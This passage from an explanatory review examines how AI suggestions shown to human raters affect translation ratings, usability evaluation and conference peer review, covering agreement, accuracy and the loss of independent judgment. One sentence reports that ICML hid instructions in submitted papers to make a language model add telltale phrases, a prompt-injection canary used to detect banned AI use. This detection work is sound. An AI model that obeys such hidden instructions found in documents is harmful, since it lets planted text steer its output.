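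Zouhar and colleagues estimate that 2,000 assisted ratings would rank translation systems as consistently as 2,500 unaided ones. They measured consistency by whether a small sample of ratings gives the same ranking as the full set made by the same method. The tool alone also beat unaided translators on this test, because a rater that always applies the same standards is consistent even if those standards are wrong. The assisted scores also correlated somewhat more closely with a separate expert evaluation than unaided scores did, which is better evidence of quality.

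Zouhar and colleagues advise against using assisted ratings to evaluate automatic scoring tools, for the same reason that GPT-4's labelling score rose to 0.79. They also suspect a bias towards translation systems built on the same model as the tool. Both the tool and the assisted translators ranked a GPT-4 system first, although that system may simply have been the best.

A stronger test compares assisted raters with people who started from different marks, because the two groups can't agree merely by keeping the same suggestions. In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) asked professional translators to revise error marks made by themselves, another translator or an automatic system, without telling them which. Translators who started from automatic marks ended up closer to other translators' revised human marks than those who started from scratch did, except in one comparison,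 which was a tie.

The separation wasn't complete, because the same few translators worked on each text more than once and some handled both human and automatic marks. A second look at the text may account for part of the improvement and part of the time saved, which was 12% for Chinese-to-English and 2% for English-to-German.

Riley and colleagues also inserted false error marks among human ones to see which translators would leave them in place. On average, translators kept 13% of the false marks unchanged in one language pair and 25% in the other, but one translator kept 79%. A low average can therefore conceal a reviewer who accepts most false marks.

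### Problems in usability videos

Usability evaluators watch recordings of people using a product and note where the users have trouble. Different evaluators notice different problems in the same recording, which researchers call the evaluator effect. A company might want more agreement about which problems are real, but it also benefits from evaluators who notice different things.

In *Human-AI Collaboration for UX Evaluation*, Fan, Yang and colleagues (2021) showed 24 evaluators suggested problems either all together before the analysis or one by one as the video played. Researchers simulated the AI. Without explanations, evaluators found more problems and spent longer on the analysis when suggestions appeared during the video. Adding explanations to suggestions shown beforehand had the same two effects. The suggestions seem to have encouraged closer work instead of saving time.

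A later experiment, *Enhancing UX Evaluation Through Collaboration with Conversational AI Assistants* (Kuang, Li and colleagues, 2024), compared suggestions that appeared before, during or after a possible problem. *It Became My Buddy, But I'm Not Afraid to Disagree* (Kuang, Jahangirzadeh Soure and colleagues, 2026) followed 12 professional evaluators through five sessions over three weeks to see what happens once the novelty of an assistant wears off. Each evaluator worked without an assistant, with one designed to resemble a novice, and with a more accurate one designed to resemble an experienced evaluator.

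| Average per video | No assistant | Novice assistant | Experienced assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems reported by each evaluator | 5.5 | 6.6 | 8.2 |
| Different problems reported by four evaluators together | 8.6 | 9.3 | 10.3 |
| Agreement (Fleiss' kappa, for more than two people) | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.62 |

With the experienced assistant, evaluators agreed more and produced a longer combined list, so the greater agreement didn't reduce the variety of problems in the final report. But the assistant suggested an average of 7.7 problems per video. If at least one evaluator accepted each suggestion, the four evaluators together added only about 2.6 problems that it had missed. So the evaluators may have contributed less even though the list was longer. The counts also include every reported problem, whether or not it was real.

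Trust fell in the second session, as evaluators noticed the assistants' mistakes, and recovered from the third session onward. Around then, some evaluators began accepting or editing suggestions with hardly a pause in the video, and about two thirds worked this way by the last session. Evaluators seem to have spent less time checking suggestions, though the share they accepted did not rise detectably.

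### Peer review

Peer review depends on separate opinions because editors use disagreements to find a paper's strengths and weaknesses. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot at the AAAI-26 artificial intelligence conference, which added one clearly labelled AI review to each of the 22,977 papers in its full review process. The AI reviews gave no score or recommendation, and each paper also received at least two human reviews. Senior committee members could read all of the reviews before deciding which papers should advance.

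The survey drew 5,834 responses from authors and committee members, who rated AI reviews above human ones on six of nine criteria, including finding technical errors. Among committee members, 46.6% agreed that the AI had raised concerns a human would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% agreed that it had missed points a human would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said the AI review had changed their view of the paper.

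These figures support using AI reviews to catch overlooked points, but respondents chose whether to answer, and people may not notice how an AI has influenced them. Every paper in the pilot had an AI review, so Biswas and colleagues couldn't compare decisions with and without one. The survey also doesn't show whether committee members agreed more or saved time. Some respondents complained that the AI reviews were too long and gave them extra work.

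The ICML 2026 machine learning conference ran a randomized comparison of rules about using AI, not of the effects of showing reviewers a particular AI review. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) report in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* that some reviewers could use language models to understand papers and polish their writing, but not to judge the work, while others could not use them at all.

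| | AI prohibited | Limited AI use allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Average paper score, out of 6 | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Spread of paper scores (standard deviation) | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Papers accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Average review length | 3,383 characters | 3,633 characters |

Reviewers' confidence was also nearly the same. There was almost no difference in scores either in a second comparison, which used reviews of the same 940 papers by reviewers under different rules. But in an anonymous survey, 22.5% of reviewers banned from using a language model reported using one anyway, compared with 91.5% of those allowed to.

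What the trial can show about the effect of AI use depends on how much the rules changed reviewers' behaviour. In the 940-paper comparison, the margin of error on scores was about 0.07 points. If the rules changed AI use by 69 percentage points, as the survey suggests, the results would be consistent with an average effect from using AI of up to about 0.1 points. An AI-text detector found a gap of only 13 percentage points between the two groups. If that were the real difference in use, an effect of about half a point would also be consistent with the results. The detector can't identify reviewers who used AI only to understand a paper, so it may understate the difference.

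Reviews can also become more alike in content without any change in scores. *Impact of large language models on peer review opinions* (2026) found that reviewers who used language models devoted more of their reports to summary and less to originality. The study was observational, so those reviewers may have differed from the rest in other ways. But at AAAI-26, the most common criticism in written comments on the AI reviews was also that they judged novelty and significance poorly.

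### When agreement is worth having

The case for showing AI outputs to reviewers is strongest where people have agreed on what to measure and variation between reviewers is mostly noise. For example, a translation system's ranking should not depend on which translator rated it. AI can also find things that people miss, and its judgments may be better than theirs. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compared AI reviews of 124 papers with reviews by well-paid academics. Both an AI judge and former journal editors preferred the AI reviews, which made incorrect claims roughly a third as often as the human reviews.

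Time savings are a weaker argument for showing AI outputs. Translators saved between 2% and 12% of their time, but crowdworkers labelling conversations took longer, and usability evaluators sometimes did too because the suggestions gave them more to investigate.

The case for independent labels is strongest where disagreement is itself informative. If people from different backgrounds disagree about whether a comment is hateful, a shared suggestion may hide that disagreement. Even where reviewers are trying to measure the same thing, copying makes additional reviewers less useful. If n equally good reviewers make errors with a correlation of ρ, averaging their scores is worth as much as averaging

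n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent scores. With a correlation of 0.2, three reviewers are worth about 2.1 independent ones. If they all consult the same AI and the correlation rises to 0.6, they are worth about 1.4. This loss may be acceptable if the AI makes each reviewer much more accurate. But a better review of one paper doesn't show that a whole field should rely on the same model's taste, and King and Worthington did not measure such collective effects.

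### Keeping an unaided sample

An organization can use AI suggestions for most items and still keep some judgments independent by having people label a random sample without seeing any AI output. It can then score the AI using only those labels. In the two-coder example, a sample of 100 excerpts would put the AI's score at about 64%, with a margin of error of 11 points, which is enough to show that the 99% was inflated. The same sample would show whether suggestions had made a theme look more common.

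Giving the unaided items to people who haven't worked with the AI is safer, since a coder who has seen its labels on hundreds of excerpts may apply its standards to the next one. The organization also has to check that the unaided group isn't using AI. ICML hid instructions in papers that made a language model add telltale phrases to its output, but this flagged only about 1.5% of reviews written under a ban on AI use, far below the 22.5% of reviewers who admitted using AI. If people in the comparison group secretly use similar tools, the display's effect on judgments will look smaller than it is.

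Judge-first display can preserve an independent opinion on every item if the organization saves each reviewer's first answer. A Stanford funding programme did something similar for a whole selection round. According to Stanford's *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding*, staff ran their usual process and then showed AI reports to key decision-makers before they settled the final shortlist. This let them see what the reports added.

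*Do AI-Generated Assessments Affect Social Impact Scoring by Human Evaluators?* (Banal-Estañol, 2025), a registered trial, adds a control for score changes that people would have made anyway. Its plan calls for 149 assessors and about 800 reviews. Most assessors score a proposal's social impact from 1 to 10, then see either neutral evidence selected by an AI or the same evidence in persuasive language, and may revise their score. For a few proposals, assessors are told that there is no AI assessment but can still revise, so the researchers can measure how much scores change without one. The registration, last updated in January 2026, contains no results.

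The trial will also compare scores with what some funded projects later achieved, which could show whether revisions made the scores more accurate or only moved them closer to the AI's. Rejected proposals have no such outcomes, so the comparison can't show whether the AI would have helped assessors recognize the good ones among them.
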